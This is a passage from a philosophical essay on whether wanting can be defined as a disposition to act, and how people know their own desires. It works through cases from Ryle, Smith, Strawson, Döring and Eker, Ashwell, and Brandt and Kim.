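# Dispositional analyses of desire and the agent's own knowledge of what he wants

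## What is a desire, and what is odd about knowing one's own?

A desire is the state of mind a person is in when he wants something. Suppose a man at his desk wants a cup of tea. He says "I want some tea" without checking anything. A colleague across the room saw him glance at the kettle and knows that he usually has tea around four, so she concludes that he probably wants some now. They believe the same thing about him, and both may be right, but she needed evidence and he apparently did not.

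Philosophers most commonly give a dispositional account of desire, on which wanting tea is roughly being disposed to do what would get you tea. They have also tried to explain how people know what they want, but the two projects have had surprisingly little to do with each other. Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, complains that writers on how we know our desires hardly say what desires are, while writers on the nature of desire seldom ask how people would know their own desires if their theories were true.

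Philosophers disagree less about what a desire tends to do than about what makes a state a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't do so at once she will feel the urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant. Her thoughts keep returning to tea, and it strikes her as a good idea. So her desire affects how she acts, feels and thinks. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects a state must tend to have to be a desire at all. On the simplest and most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential, and Nora's pleasant thoughts about tea merely accompany it.

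### Dispositions

Crane (1995), in his *Introduction* to a volume of debate about dispositions, gives a working definition of a disposition as a property such that something with this property would change, or bring about some change, under certain conditions. The standard example is fragility, since a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Philosophers usually call the blow the "stimulus condition" and the breaking the "manifestation". A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Crane borrows a similar example from D. H. Mellor, in which a nuclear power station has safety precautions because its fuel is disposed to explode in certain circumstances. If the precautions always work, the fuel never explodes, but it would be absurd to conclude that there had been nothing to take precautions against.

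According to the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if it were struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives counterexamples. If the glass were packed carefully in a padded box, it would not break when struck, because the padding would protect it, yet it seems as fragile as ever. This is called masking, where something blocks the manifestation while the disposition remains. Other kinds of interference remove the disposition itself. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire dead at the very moment a conductor touches it, so the wire really does stop being live.

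Some philosophers, Choi and Gundersen among them, deny that the packed glass refutes the analysis. They say that it is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. One can answer that an identical glass on the shelf is fragile, and that it is odd for a thing to lose its fragility by going into a box. That answer relies on David Lewis's assumption that a thing's dispositions depend only on how the thing is in itself. The case for masking looks stronger with desires, since we would still say that a man wants tea when someone has locked the kitchen.

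For the man at the desk, the triggering conditions are largely other states of mind. In Peterson's similar example, a person who wants a glass of Syrah might need to believe that the wine is within easy reach and that drinking it won't kill him before he goes to get one. He might also need other desires, such as a desire for a pleasurable experience. Likewise, if the man at the desk believes that there is tea in the kitchen, and nothing more pressing occurs to him, he gets up and fills the kettle. That is a manifestation of his desire, and on some theories so is the slight pleasure he feels when somebody offers him tea. If he is stuck on the telephone, the call masks the desire. (One could instead count being free to get up among the triggering conditions, but he still wants the tea either way.) He may also fill the kettle without wanting any tea himself, because a visitor has asked for some.

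Wanting tea has many possible manifestations rather than a single one. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle thought this typical of the dispositions that matter most in people. Even a hard object not only resists pressure but would also make a sharp sound if hit, hurt anyone who ran into it, and so on indefinitely. In Ryle's example, Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through a thousand different situations to show her particular kind of pride.

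Ryle also thought that a statement such as "this glass is brittle" reports no hidden fact about the glass, a view many later philosophers reject. He called such a statement an inference-ticket because it entitles us to infer "it broke" from "someone struck the glass", and he thought there was nothing more to the brittleness than the truth of such conditionals. Realists about dispositions, such as D. M. Armstrong and Martin, reply that something must make a true statement true. In the glass this would be something like its molecular structure, and in a person, Armstrong thought, a state of the brain. Martin's electrical examples support the realists. Suppose a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The sentence "current would flow if a conductor touched this wire" is then true, though the wire is dead, so being live must involve more than the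 conditional. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, adds that Ryle confused what our concept of a mental state contains with what the state itself is. The concept might consist only of conditionals, and the state might still involve something going on in the person at the time. This matters for self-knowledge because, if the realists are right, there is something in the man now that he could perhaps detect, whereas on Ryle's view there is only the truth about what he would do.

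### Standing and occurrent desires

Nora's desire for tea is on her mind, but many desires are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire contrasts her with Ben, who wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them and spends most of that time thinking about other things. Ben has a standing desire, one that a person has even when it is not on his mind. A sleeping father still wants his children to be healthy. An occurrent desire, such as a felt craving for water, is present in consciousness at a particular time. Usage varies, and the encyclopedia entry counts a desire as occurrent if it plays any role in the person's mind. On that definition, a man whose unnoticed wish for a new inkstand makes him clumsily smash the old one has an occurrent desire that he is unaware of.

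Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that Ben merely has a disposition to start wanting skates from time to time. But standing desires seem to explain things. For example, when Nora is delighted to notice a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new kinds of tea. Other philosophers, whom Peterson calls strict dispositionalists, hold that all desires are dispositional states. They would have to treat a craving either as something a desire gives rise to or as a disposition itself.

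Whoever is right, Ben can tell a friend that he wants new skates as soon as the friend asks, even if he hasn't thought about them all day. People can readily say what they want even when they don't crave it.

### Two ways of using "want"

It can also be unclear whether the verb "want" applies. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man badly wants to get out for some fresh air. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. He goes with a sinking heart and spends the afternoon trying to cheer the acquaintance up. Gosling would say that the man did not want to make the visit. But nobody forced him, so a reader may well think he must have wanted to go more than he wanted the walk.

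Heathwood answers that both are right, because "want" has two senses. In the broad sense, a person wants whatever moves him to act, so he wants to do anything he does voluntarily. How strongly he wants it depends on what he would have chosen over what. In the narrow sense, a person wants what appeals to him, and he can do things he has no desire to do. Several other philosophers draw much the same distinction under other names, such as Wayne Davis's "volitive" and "appetitive" desire. Derek Parfit gives the shortest argument for it. Two friends are planning a day together, and one says that he doesn't want them to do what he wants them to do, but what the other wants. The remark makes sense, but it would contradict itself if "want" had only one meaning. This argument may be too quick, because the speaker might be using the word in one sense throughout while thinking first of the activity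 by itself and then of the whole day with his friend.

Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, sees little reason to think the word ambiguous. In his example, he goes to dinner at an Indian restaurant with a man whose company he does not much care for. He dislikes the food too, but the man would take offence if he stayed away and would refuse to publish Byrne's poetry. During the meal he thinks that he really does not want to be doing this. Byrne takes the thought at face value. He calls it "something of a philosophical dogma" that people always want to do what they intentionally do, and holds that an intention could have got him to the restaurant without any desire to be there.

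This dispute is partly about words, since Byrne and Heathwood agree that a person can choose to do something that does not appeal to him at all. But the choice of sense matters for defining wanting. Byrne was disposed to go to that dinner, so a definition of wanting as a disposition to act suits the broad sense much better than the narrow one.

### Peculiar and privileged access

Byrne's main subject is how people know what they want, and he begins by distinguishing two ideas that are often called "privileged access". The phrase comes from Ryle, who used it for a view he wanted to refute, on which a mind is constantly aware of everything in it, can also inspect some of its contents by a sort of inner perception, and never makes a mistake about them. Byrne finds the constant awareness extremely implausible. In one of his examples, an office worker named Pam momentarily cannot recall her new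 officemate's name, though it is on the tip of her tongue. She does believe that his name is Andy, since otherwise nothing would explain why the name comes back to her on the train home. But while she is trying to recall it, she is in no position to know that she believes this.

Byrne keeps a more modest version of the old picture. People have *peculiar access* to their own mental states if they have a way of knowing them that nobody else can use. They have *privileged access* if their beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. Neither requires that anyone be infallible. Some authors use "privileged access" for the two together, including Peterson, who doubts that anyone could have such access to a disposition.

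Jim is sitting quietly in his cubicle, and he wants a cup of tea. He can know this without observing anything he does, so he has peculiar access to his desire. To find out what his colleague Pam wants, he has to ask her or watch her. He sees her heading for the office kitchen at her usual coffee time and concludes that she wants coffee, but she drank her coffee earlier and now wants a chocolate biscuit. Jim might conceivably be wrong about his own desire for tea as well, but people would usually treat what he says about it as almost beyond challenge, so he also has privileged access.

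Byrne thinks Jim earns his authority by what he does next, and that we are not just being polite in granting it. Jim drinks the tea that is available and is visibly satisfied, which is what an observer would have been waiting to see. His authority has limits. If Jim announced that he wanted to run a paper company, or to stay single for ever, a friend could reasonably wonder whether he really did. Byrne allows that beliefs about one's desires may in general be somewhat less secure than beliefs about one's beliefs.

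Either kind of access can occur without the other. A person who is anxious or depressed may have a way of telling that he is, one that nobody else can use, and still be rather bad at it. Byrne's other example compares self-knowledge with beliefs about the outside world. People are often more reliable about what they believe than about whether it is true. Jim, for example, may be wrong that it is raining, because the rain stopped an hour ago, and yet know that he *believes* it is raining. The reverse holds for what people know. Jim knows that John Ford directed *The Searchers*, and he doesn't need to look up evidence about himself to know that he knows it. But it is easier to be right about who directed the film than to be right that one knows who did, since the second requires the first and something more.

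A person could have privileged access to his desires without having peculiar access to them. Suppose Jim could find out what he wanted only by watching himself, just as he watches Pam. He would have no special method, but he would always be in his own company and have years of observations to go on, so his beliefs about his own desires might well be safer than his beliefs about hers. Ryle's position allows for this, since he held that a person's judgements of his own performances do not differ in kind from his judgements of other people's.

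The man who wants tea does not seem to be in that position. His colleague could test many of the conditionals that are true of him by putting a cup on his desk, or taking it away, and watching his face. He says what he wants without testing any of them. Suppose she had a complete list of his dispositions to act, feel and think. What about his knowledge of what he wants would the list leave out?

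## Can wanting be defined as being disposed to act?

According to a behavioural analysis, wanting tea is nothing more than being disposed to act so as to get it, so the colleague's list could mention only what the man is disposed to do and still leave nothing out. In *The Nature of Desire*, a collection they edited, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desire is essentially a motivational state the main dogma about desire. They complain that most philosophers since Hume have assumed this view and that few have defended it in detail. The view is also harder to state than it seems.

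### From trying to being disposed

G. E. M. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". She called trying a sign of wanting, but suppose we made it the definition, so that to want a mango is to be trying to get one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the case of Janet, who has a craving for a yellow mango when she is out of mangoes and isn't willing to go shopping. She wants a mango and is not trying to get one. But she would try if it were less trouble, which suggests a better definition:

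*To want p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p.*

Here "p" stands for a state of affairs, such as Janet's having a mango. This definition lets Janet want the mango while she stays on the sofa. But it also wrongly implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, since she is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, borrows another example from Bernard Williams, in which a man wants a gin and tonic and drinks from the glass in front of him, believing that it contains one. The glass actually contains gin mixed with petrol. Since the man is disposed to act in a way that results in his drinking petrol, the definition implies that he wants to drink petrol, which he doesn't.

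Both cases go wrong because the definition ignores what the person believes about the results of his actions. So philosophers usually add a reference to belief:

*To want p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p.*

The man picks up the glass because he thinks it will get him a gin and tonic, and if he learned that it contained petrol, he would put it down and go to the bar. The woman stutters, but not because she thinks it a good way to produce a stutter. Like the man, Janet is disposed to act according to her beliefs, and would try the fridge, the shop or a friend depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She may never do any of these things, perhaps because she is asleep or wants something else more. Her disposition would then be masked, like the fragility of a glass protected by packing.

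### Ryle, Armstrong and Smith

Ryle had already included belief in a formula of this kind in 1949, though he was explaining vanity rather than desire. He thought that a man who boasts from vanity takes any chance of being admired and envied, and then "does whatever he thinks will produce the admiration and envy of others". Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, endorses Anscombe's objection that a man can boast from vanity once in his life without being vain, so his motive on that occasion cannot be a general tendency to behave vainly. The objection does less damage to a definition of desire, because a disposition can be brief. The boaster may have been disposed to do whatever would make people admire him for only the length of one dinner. Donald Davidson allowed that Anscombe's kind of criticism may be just, but pointed out that even the one-time boaster wants admiration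 and believes that boasting will win it. He concluded that Ryle's analysis depends on such pairs of wants and beliefs rather than eliminating them.

D. M. Armstrong kept the connection with behaviour but dropped Ryle's idea that nothing lies behind the behaviour. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) he treated a mental state as a state of the person apt to cause a certain sort of behaviour. Later writers most often discuss Michael Smith's version, which he first set out fully in 1987 and developed in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

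One of Smith's reasons for defining desire as a disposition to act is that a desire does not seem to be a feeling. Holton (2009) explains the argument in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, a set of lecture notes on Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Perhaps hunger must feel like something, but most desires need not, and even a hungry person may be too distracted to notice any feeling. If a desire is not a feeling, Smith thinks, we can identify it by what it does, which is to dispose a person to act in certain ways given certain beliefs.

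Smith's other reason is that a motive is a state of mind that embodies having a goal, which he argues a belief could never do. He relies on a contrast that philosophers call "direction of fit" and usually explain with an example of Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list, since a mismatch with the world is a reason to change the belief, while a goal is like the shopper's, since a mismatch is a reason to change the world.

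Smith tried to replace this metaphor with something more exact. He proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to endure and to dispose him to bring p about. For example, a man who sees that his cup is empty stops believing that he has tea, but he still wants it and fills the kettle.

Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, agrees that this is true of most beliefs and desires but doubts that it is what makes them different. Hume noticed that absence sometimes strengthens our affections and sometimes weakens them. Some desires, such as a desire to stay in a warm bath, last as long as a person perceives that he has what he wants. Petersson thinks the problem is especially serious for Smith, who also holds that a desire's role determines what it is a desire *for*. We can't identify a state as a desire for tea by checking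 whether it survives the perception that there is no tea, unless we have some other way of telling that the state is about tea.

### Defining belief and desire together

The improved definition of wanting uses the word "believes", and the natural behavioural account of belief mentions desire. On that account, someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy his desires if there were tea in the kitchen. Robert Stalnaker gives such a pair of definitions in *Inquiry* (1984). A person desires that p, on Stalnaker's account, when he is disposed to do what would generally lead to p if his beliefs were true. He believes that p when he is disposed to do what would generally get him the things he desires if p, and the rest of what he believes, were true. Because each definition relies on the other term, a reader who understood neither word could not learn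 either from its own definition.

Rewording the definition would not remove the circle, because what a man who wants tea does depends on what he believes. If the man at his desk believes that the tea has run out, he may stay where he is, and if he believes that his doctor has hidden it in the filing cabinet, he may go there. No single behaviour always goes with wanting tea, so nobody could carry out the old behaviourist plan of translating "he wants tea" into a statement about movements alone.

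The usual reply is to define belief and desire together. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each mention both unknowns, and neither is enough to find x, but from the two together we can work out that x is 6 and y is 4. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed a similar method for states of mind. We write down how perception, belief, desire and action are connected, leaving blanks in place of the words "belief" and "desire". For example, one kind of state tends to arise when a person sees a tin of tea in the cupboard, another kind tends to last while his cup is empty, and when he has both he tends to open the cupboard. Beliefs and desires are then whatever states in him fit the two blanks, so neither word is used to define the other.

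I think of this as a good reply to the charge of circularity, but it changes the analysis.

Wanting tea is no longer a disposition that the man has on its own account. It is one half of a two-part role, and something has to tell the halves apart. Petersson shows the difficulty with an automatic pilot that steers a ship by satellite. The pilot contains a map and a destination, and both of them make the rudder respond to signals in pre-set ways. From the movements of the rudder alone, nobody could tell which was the map. So the joint definition needs a real difference in how beliefs and desires respond to evidence, and Smith's attempt to state that difference is the part that Petersson disputes. (Different pairs of belief and desire may also fit the same behaviour, which is a practical problem for observers.)

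### The disposition without the desire

Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the belief may itself dispose him to serve that way, as often happens when people are nervous. If so, he is disposed to do something he believes will produce a double fault, but he does not want to double fault.

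One answer is that the nervous player doesn't satisfy the definition. Somebody who wanted to double fault would be disposed to do whatever he believed would cause a double fault, such as tapping the ball gently into the net, and the nervous player has no such tendency. But we can imagine a player with worse nerves who, whenever he thinks of a way to double fault, immediately finds himself doing it. He would satisfy the definition and still not seem to want to lose the point.

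Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold instead that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce actions that satisfy it. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping is its function. Similarly, a belief that one is about to double fault may cause a double fault, but causing one is not the function of such beliefs. This view accounts for both tennis players, but it gives up the claim that wanting is being disposed to act, since a desire might fail to dispose the person who has it to do anything, just as a diseased heart may fail to pump.

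Acts of duty are harder for this definition to handle. The man who gives up his walk to visit a depressed acquaintance does what he believes will cheer the acquaintance up, though the visit doesn't appeal to him. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, think that a judgement that something is good or obligatory can move a person to act without a desire. If they are right, a parent who goes to a school meeting because she ought to and one who goes because she loves meetings may have the same disposition to get there, though only the second wants to go. Millikan and Papineau's answer does not help, because judgements of duty may also be for moving people to act.

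Smith replies that the dutiful parent has a desire as well as a judgement. Her judgement may explain why she wants to go, but it isn't her motive. He compares her to someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, and so comes to believe that q. The earlier beliefs explain the new one, but nobody would call them his motives for holding it. In the same way, a judgement of duty might produce a desire in a rational person, and the desire would then supply the goal.

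This reply depends on the claim that no belief can embody a goal, and Holton finds the argument for that claim confused. Take the belief that racism is wrong. A person ought to give it up if racism turns out not to be wrong, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. It might also dispose the person to make the world less racist. That would be impossible only if the same content had to fit the world and have the world fit it, but here there are two contents, that racism is wrong and that there be less racism. Holton thinks Smith can still argue that such a state explains nothing that a belief and a desire together would not. That is an argument from economy, which is much weaker than a proof that no such state could exist.

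Lewis gave a different argument against the idea that wanting something goes with judging it good. He argued that standard decision theory leads to inconsistencies if a rational person is always motivated to bring something about exactly as much as she believes it to be good, because she must revise her beliefs and her motives by different rules. Others have replied by reformulating the idea or by denying that decision theory captures what we mean by goodness and desire.

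One could also count whatever moved the dutiful parent as a desire. Davidson's term "pro-attitude" is wide enough for this, and Smith is willing to use it when someone objects that hopes and wishes are not desires. Holton warns that if a pro-attitude is just anything that gets a person to act, it becomes trivial that people always act from one. He adds that intentions also seem to move people but differ from desires, for example by being more under our control. Byrne's dinner at the Indian restaurant may be an example. None of this matters much in Heathwood's broad sense of "want", where the parent counts as wanting to go to the meeting just because she goes voluntarily. In his narrow sense she does not want to go, and adjusting the list of things she would *do* seems unlikely to change that.

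### Desires that no action could satisfy

The definition may also exclude some real desires. The encyclopedia entry lists examples from Timothy Schroeder: wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour whatever one does. The person can do nothing to bring any of these about, so it is hard to see how wanting them could be a disposition to act.

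The committee example is the easiest to deal with. In Lauria and Deonna's collection, Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker point out that someone who wants a committee to decide in his favour without his intervention will refrain from anything he regards as interfering. His desire therefore still disposes him to act. If he hears that a well-connected uncle is about to make telephone calls on his behalf, he will ask the uncle not to.

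Döring and Eker's full principle is that if an agent *a* desires at a time *t* that p, then for any type of act φ, *a* is disposed at *t* to do φ in circumstances where *a* takes doing φ to be conducive to p. Here φ includes speaking and mental acts such as imagining. They claim only that this holds for every desire, and allow that there may be more to desiring. In Schroeder's original example, an ancient Greek mathematician, whom they call Pythagoras, wants pi to turn out irrational and knows that he can do nothing about it. Döring and Eker ask what he would do if he came to think, wrongly, that some act of his would help. They see no reason to doubt that he would do it. Someone who wishes he had never been born might likewise be disposed to pull a lever if he became convinced that it would change the past. The encyclopedia entry attributes a similar defence to David Wall, who holds that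 the dispositions exist even in these cases, though moderately reasonable people are unlikely ever to act on them.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks that this defence makes dispositions too easy to have. If the triggering conditions can include anything, he could say that he is now disposed to create universes, since he would do so if he turned into a god with that purpose. He proposes that the conditions may not include changes in a person's beliefs about what is desirable or what would bring about a desired outcome. Without some such rule, he argues, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable and the occasion right. In Milligan's view, someone who would act only if he changed his mind about what works has only a disposition to *acquire* a disposition. He notes that Smith (1998), in *Galen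 Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, regards the distinction as a quibble.

The Gandhi example supports only half of this rule. It shows that we should not change what a person finds desirable and then infer his dispositions from the result, since we would have altered what we were asking about. It gives no reason against changing his beliefs about how to get what he wants. To find out whether a guest wants tea, we can sensibly ask what she would do if she learned where her host keeps it. Milligan's rule implies that she is not yet disposed to open the right cupboard, only disposed to acquire that disposition, which seems a strange thing to say about somebody who is looking for the tea.

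A defender of the definition could instead deny that Pythagoras has a desire, and call his state a wish. Milligan gives a good example against doing this too quickly. A man's friend has written a paper arguing that "torter", a strange substance on a distant planet, is really H2O. The man has no interest in distant planets, but he wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper he wants torter to be H2O, for his friend's sake. He may want this very much. Bereaved people want the dead back, as Milligan also says, even though they know they can do nothing about it, and nobody would call that a whim.

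Döring and Eker call such states wishes. They think a person cannot desire p if he is convinced that nothing he could do in any possible situation would be conducive to p. He need not have a plan, or even believe that there is something he could do, as long as he hasn't ruled everything out. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "desire". But Döring and Eker have also argued that Pythagoras has the disposition to act. If he has it and merely wishes, then the disposition is not enough for desiring. They can accept this, since they never said that it was enough. A philosopher who holds that wanting is nothing but the disposition has to either count wishes as desires or add a condition about what the person thinks he can attain.

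### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that live rooted to the ground of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and beliefs, but they lack the physiology to behave in any way. They cannot even perform mental acts such as calling up an image, though images may come to them. They have no illusion that they can influence the weather. Strawson thinks they may still want it to be sunny without being disposed to do anything.

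The Weather Watchers were never agents, so it would not be enough to answer that their dispositions are masked. A paralysed man who wants tea is still an agent, and he may well be disposed to get it even though his paralysis stops him. Milligan accepts this, and thinks it is part of what makes paralysis so frustrating.

Döring and Eker try to find dispositions in Weather Watchers anyway. They describe one named Wendy, who strongly favours a snow shower and is averse to rain. If Wendy could imagine things at will and thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, they say, she would imagine snow. They deny that the same holds for rain. Since Wendy is necessarily incapable of imagining anything at will, both conditionals begin with something impossible, and the standard logic of such conditionals counts them both as true for that reason alone. Döring and Eker reject this treatment. The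 conditional about snow seems true to them and the one about rain false, and they think the difference lies in dispositions that Wendy has but can never manifest.

Strawson would object that they have turned her into an agent. He holds that the conditions for triggering a thing's disposition cannot include the thing becoming an agent. Milligan illustrates the point with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body lacks this disposition, even though it would applaud if someone organised it into a person like him.

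Something about Wendy settles that she would imagine snow and not rain, whereas nothing about the heap of chemicals settles whether it would applaud Wagner or walk out. But it is hard to say what this something is, because our only reason to accept the claim about what Wendy would do is that Döring and Eker have told us she is in favour of snow. They may well be right that every desire brings a disposition with it, even in a Weather Watcher, but it is hard to believe that her being in favour of snow *consists* in what she would do if she were a different kind of creature.

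### Conflicting desires

A woman wants coffee in the evening because she loves the taste, but she also wants not to drink it because she wants to sleep. If wanting to drink it is being disposed to drink it, and wanting not to is being disposed not to, she seems to have dispositions that exclude each other. The problem looks severe on the simple conditional analysis, which implies both that she would drink the coffee if someone offered it to her and that she would not, and these cannot both be true.

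*Desires and dispositions* (Ashwell 2009), the source of the coffee example, replies that a single thing can have conflicting dispositions, and argues for this without relying on claims about the mind. An iron ball halfway between two equal magnets makes this plausible. Each magnet would draw the ball if the other were not there, so we naturally say that the ball is disposed to move towards both, although it stays where it is. Each disposition masks the other. The woman who stands looking at the coffee machine may be in a similar position. Ashwell suggests that philosophers missed this possibility because they concentrated on beliefs, which are usually coherent with one another.

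In *Conflicts of Desire*, Ashwell turns this into a criticism of functionalism, the theory that a state of mind is whatever plays a certain role. Functionalists generally assume that all of a person's mental states together fix one set of dispositions. The woman's desires might then conflict, but her dispositions would not, because she would simply be disposed to drink the coffee or disposed to decline it. Ashwell thinks that this leaves out the experience of being torn, and that each desire brings its own disposition, which pulls against the other. If she is right, conflict counts against one way of defining belief and desire by their joint role, on which only the whole collection of states disposes a person to do anything, but not against connecting desires with dispositions. A defender of the joint definition needs to say what each desire would lead to if other desires did not interfere.

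### How a disposition explains an action

When the man at his desk gets up, his colleague explains that he wants tea. If wanting tea is only being disposed to get it, she seems to have said that he went to get tea because he was disposed to. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a doctor who says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo, cited in the encyclopedia entry, argued that desires must be distinct from action because they explain it in a way that is not trivial.

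Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting consists of a pro-attitude, such as a desire, and a belief, and that it explains the action by causing it. He did not think it mattered that dispositions are states rather than events, because we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. His view would make the colleague's explanation informative, since the man might have got up for some other reason. But causation is not quite sufficient for acting for a reason. Suppose the man wants tea so badly that his hand shakes and knocks the kettle's switch. His desire caused the kettle to boil, but he did not switch it on in order to have tea. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and after many years of work they have not agreed on how to exclude such cases.

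Alvarez, in her chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, thinks the comparison with physical dispositions is misleading. A glass can be fragile and never break, but nobody can be a smoker without having smoked, or generous without having had a generous thought or done a generous thing. She calls such dispositions "manifestation-dependent" and argues that desires are among them. A person may want to become a dentist without having done anything about it, but not, she thinks, if he has never manifested the desire in any thought, feeling or action. She supports this with the case of someone in a coma. We can say he still has his earlier desires, because he manifested them before the coma. If he wakes up and announces a new desire, we have no ground for saying he acquired it while unconscious rather than on waking.

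This may be true, but it is not enough to establish Alvarez's claim that the dependence is part of what a desire is, and not just a limit on what we can know about it. The sleeper could have acquired a desire even if we have no ground for saying that he did.

Her account of explanation is persuasive even without this. She holds that a desire explains an action by placing it in a pattern of what the person does, thinks and feels before and afterwards. The man looked at the kettle, lost the thread of his work, got up, and was annoyed to find the tin empty. When we say he wanted tea, we mean that his getting up belongs with these things rather than with a wish to avoid the telephone. This is informative, unlike the remark about opium. Alvarez does not deny that such explanations are in some sense causal, but she thinks we learn less from talk of causes than from the pattern, because philosophers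 agree so little about causation. John Hyman, in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013), is more hopeful. He argues that both sides of the old dispute about causes misunderstood dispositions and took too much of Hume's theory of causation for granted, and that recent work on dispositions can settle the dispute.

### Which objections survive

A definition that refers to belief handles the case of the stutterer, and it can allow for conflicting desires if Ashwell is right about dispositions. The circle between belief and desire is not vicious, but anyone who avoids it by defining the two jointly must still explain how they differ. Stampe's objection still applies to any definition that doesn't appeal to biological function. The cases of pi and of never having been born probably don't show that there are desires without dispositions, but they do show that the disposition is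 not sufficient for desire, unless every idle wish is a desire.

The cases of duty and of the Weather Watchers are the most serious problems for the claim that wanting is *nothing but* a disposition to act. The parent who dreads the meeting and the one who looks forward to it may do all the same things to get there, and Wendy does nothing at all. The two parents differ in how they feel about what happens, and Wendy's feelings about the weather make it natural to say that she wants snow.

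## Does adding pleasure, attention and other inward reactions repair the definition?

The two parents differ in how they feel about the school meeting, so an obvious repair is to add feelings to the definition. A mixed analysis defines wanting as a cluster of dispositions to act and to react inwardly, such as with pleasure, disappointment or attention. Ryle's account of vanity already did this in part. Michael Kremer, commenting on Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), points out that Ryle expected a vain man to talk a lot about himself, but also to have rosy daydreams about his successes and to avoid recalling his failures.

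Suppose Owen has worked for two years to become head of his department. He volunteers for projects his managers notice, and he applies as soon as the post opens. But whenever he imagines doing the job he dreads it, and when the letter of appointment comes he feels flat. On the behavioural analysis he wanted the promotion, since he was disposed to do whatever he thought would get it. But a friend who saw his face as he read the letter might well think he hadn't wanted it.

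Owen might have wanted the post only for the salary. People can want a dental appointment without enjoying the thought of the drill. Philosophers call a desire for something as a means "instrumental" and a desire for something for its own sake "intrinsic". Pleasant feelings mostly go with intrinsic desires, so let us add that Owen doesn't need the money and can't name anything else he hopes to get from the job.

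### Brandt and Kim's conditionals

Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim gave an early mixed analysis in *Wants as Explanations of Actions* (1963). They characterised wanting p by a set of conditionals about the person, which includes these:

- If he had not been expecting p and suddenly learned that it would happen, he would feel joy.
- If he had been expecting p and suddenly learned that it would not happen, he would feel disappointment.
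- If he daydreamed about p, he would find it pleasant.
- If he thought that some action would probably lead to p, he would feel an impulse to do it.

Owen clearly has the impulse and lacks the pleasant daydreams. We can infer less from his flatness on the day than it seems, because the conditional about joy concerns unexpected news, and after two years of hints he probably expected the letter. Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, makes a similar point, that the pleasure of getting something depends partly on what one expected and so is an unreliable guide to how much one wanted it. We also don't know whether Owen would have been disappointed if the post had gone to a rival. He might have been crushed or secretly relieved, and most of us would want to know which before deciding whether he wanted the post.

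Brandt and Kim described wanting as a "theoretical construct", which can be compared to magnetisation. A magnetised bar attracts iron filings, turns a compass needle and produces a current in a coil that moves past it. These effects together give the meaning of "magnetised", though no single one does, and we can then use the word to explain why the filings moved. In the same way, "he wants the promotion" would attribute to Owen a state that makes the whole set of conditionals true. This gives the explanation of his behaviour some content. If he applied because he wanted the post, he should also have been disappointed not to get it. By contrast, saying that opium has a sleep-producing power implies nothing beyond the fact that it produces sleep.

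Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, thinks that Brandt and Kim aimed at a "revisionist" view of desire but produced an "orthodox" one. On the orthodox view, desires are events as real as "furniture or plane crashes", while on the revisionist view, talk of desires is a construct we use to describe any intentional behaviour afterwards. This may not be a fault in their account, because a word can get its meaning from a theory and still refer to something real, as "magnetised" does.

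Piper has a better objection to the view that every intentional action has a desire behind it. In her chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* she considers someone who examines her motives carefully and finds no desire for what she did. If acting makes it true by definition that she desired the end, nothing she finds could count against her having desired it. Brandt and Kim's list partly avoids this problem, since a person can act even when its conditionals about joy, disappointment and daydreams are false of her.

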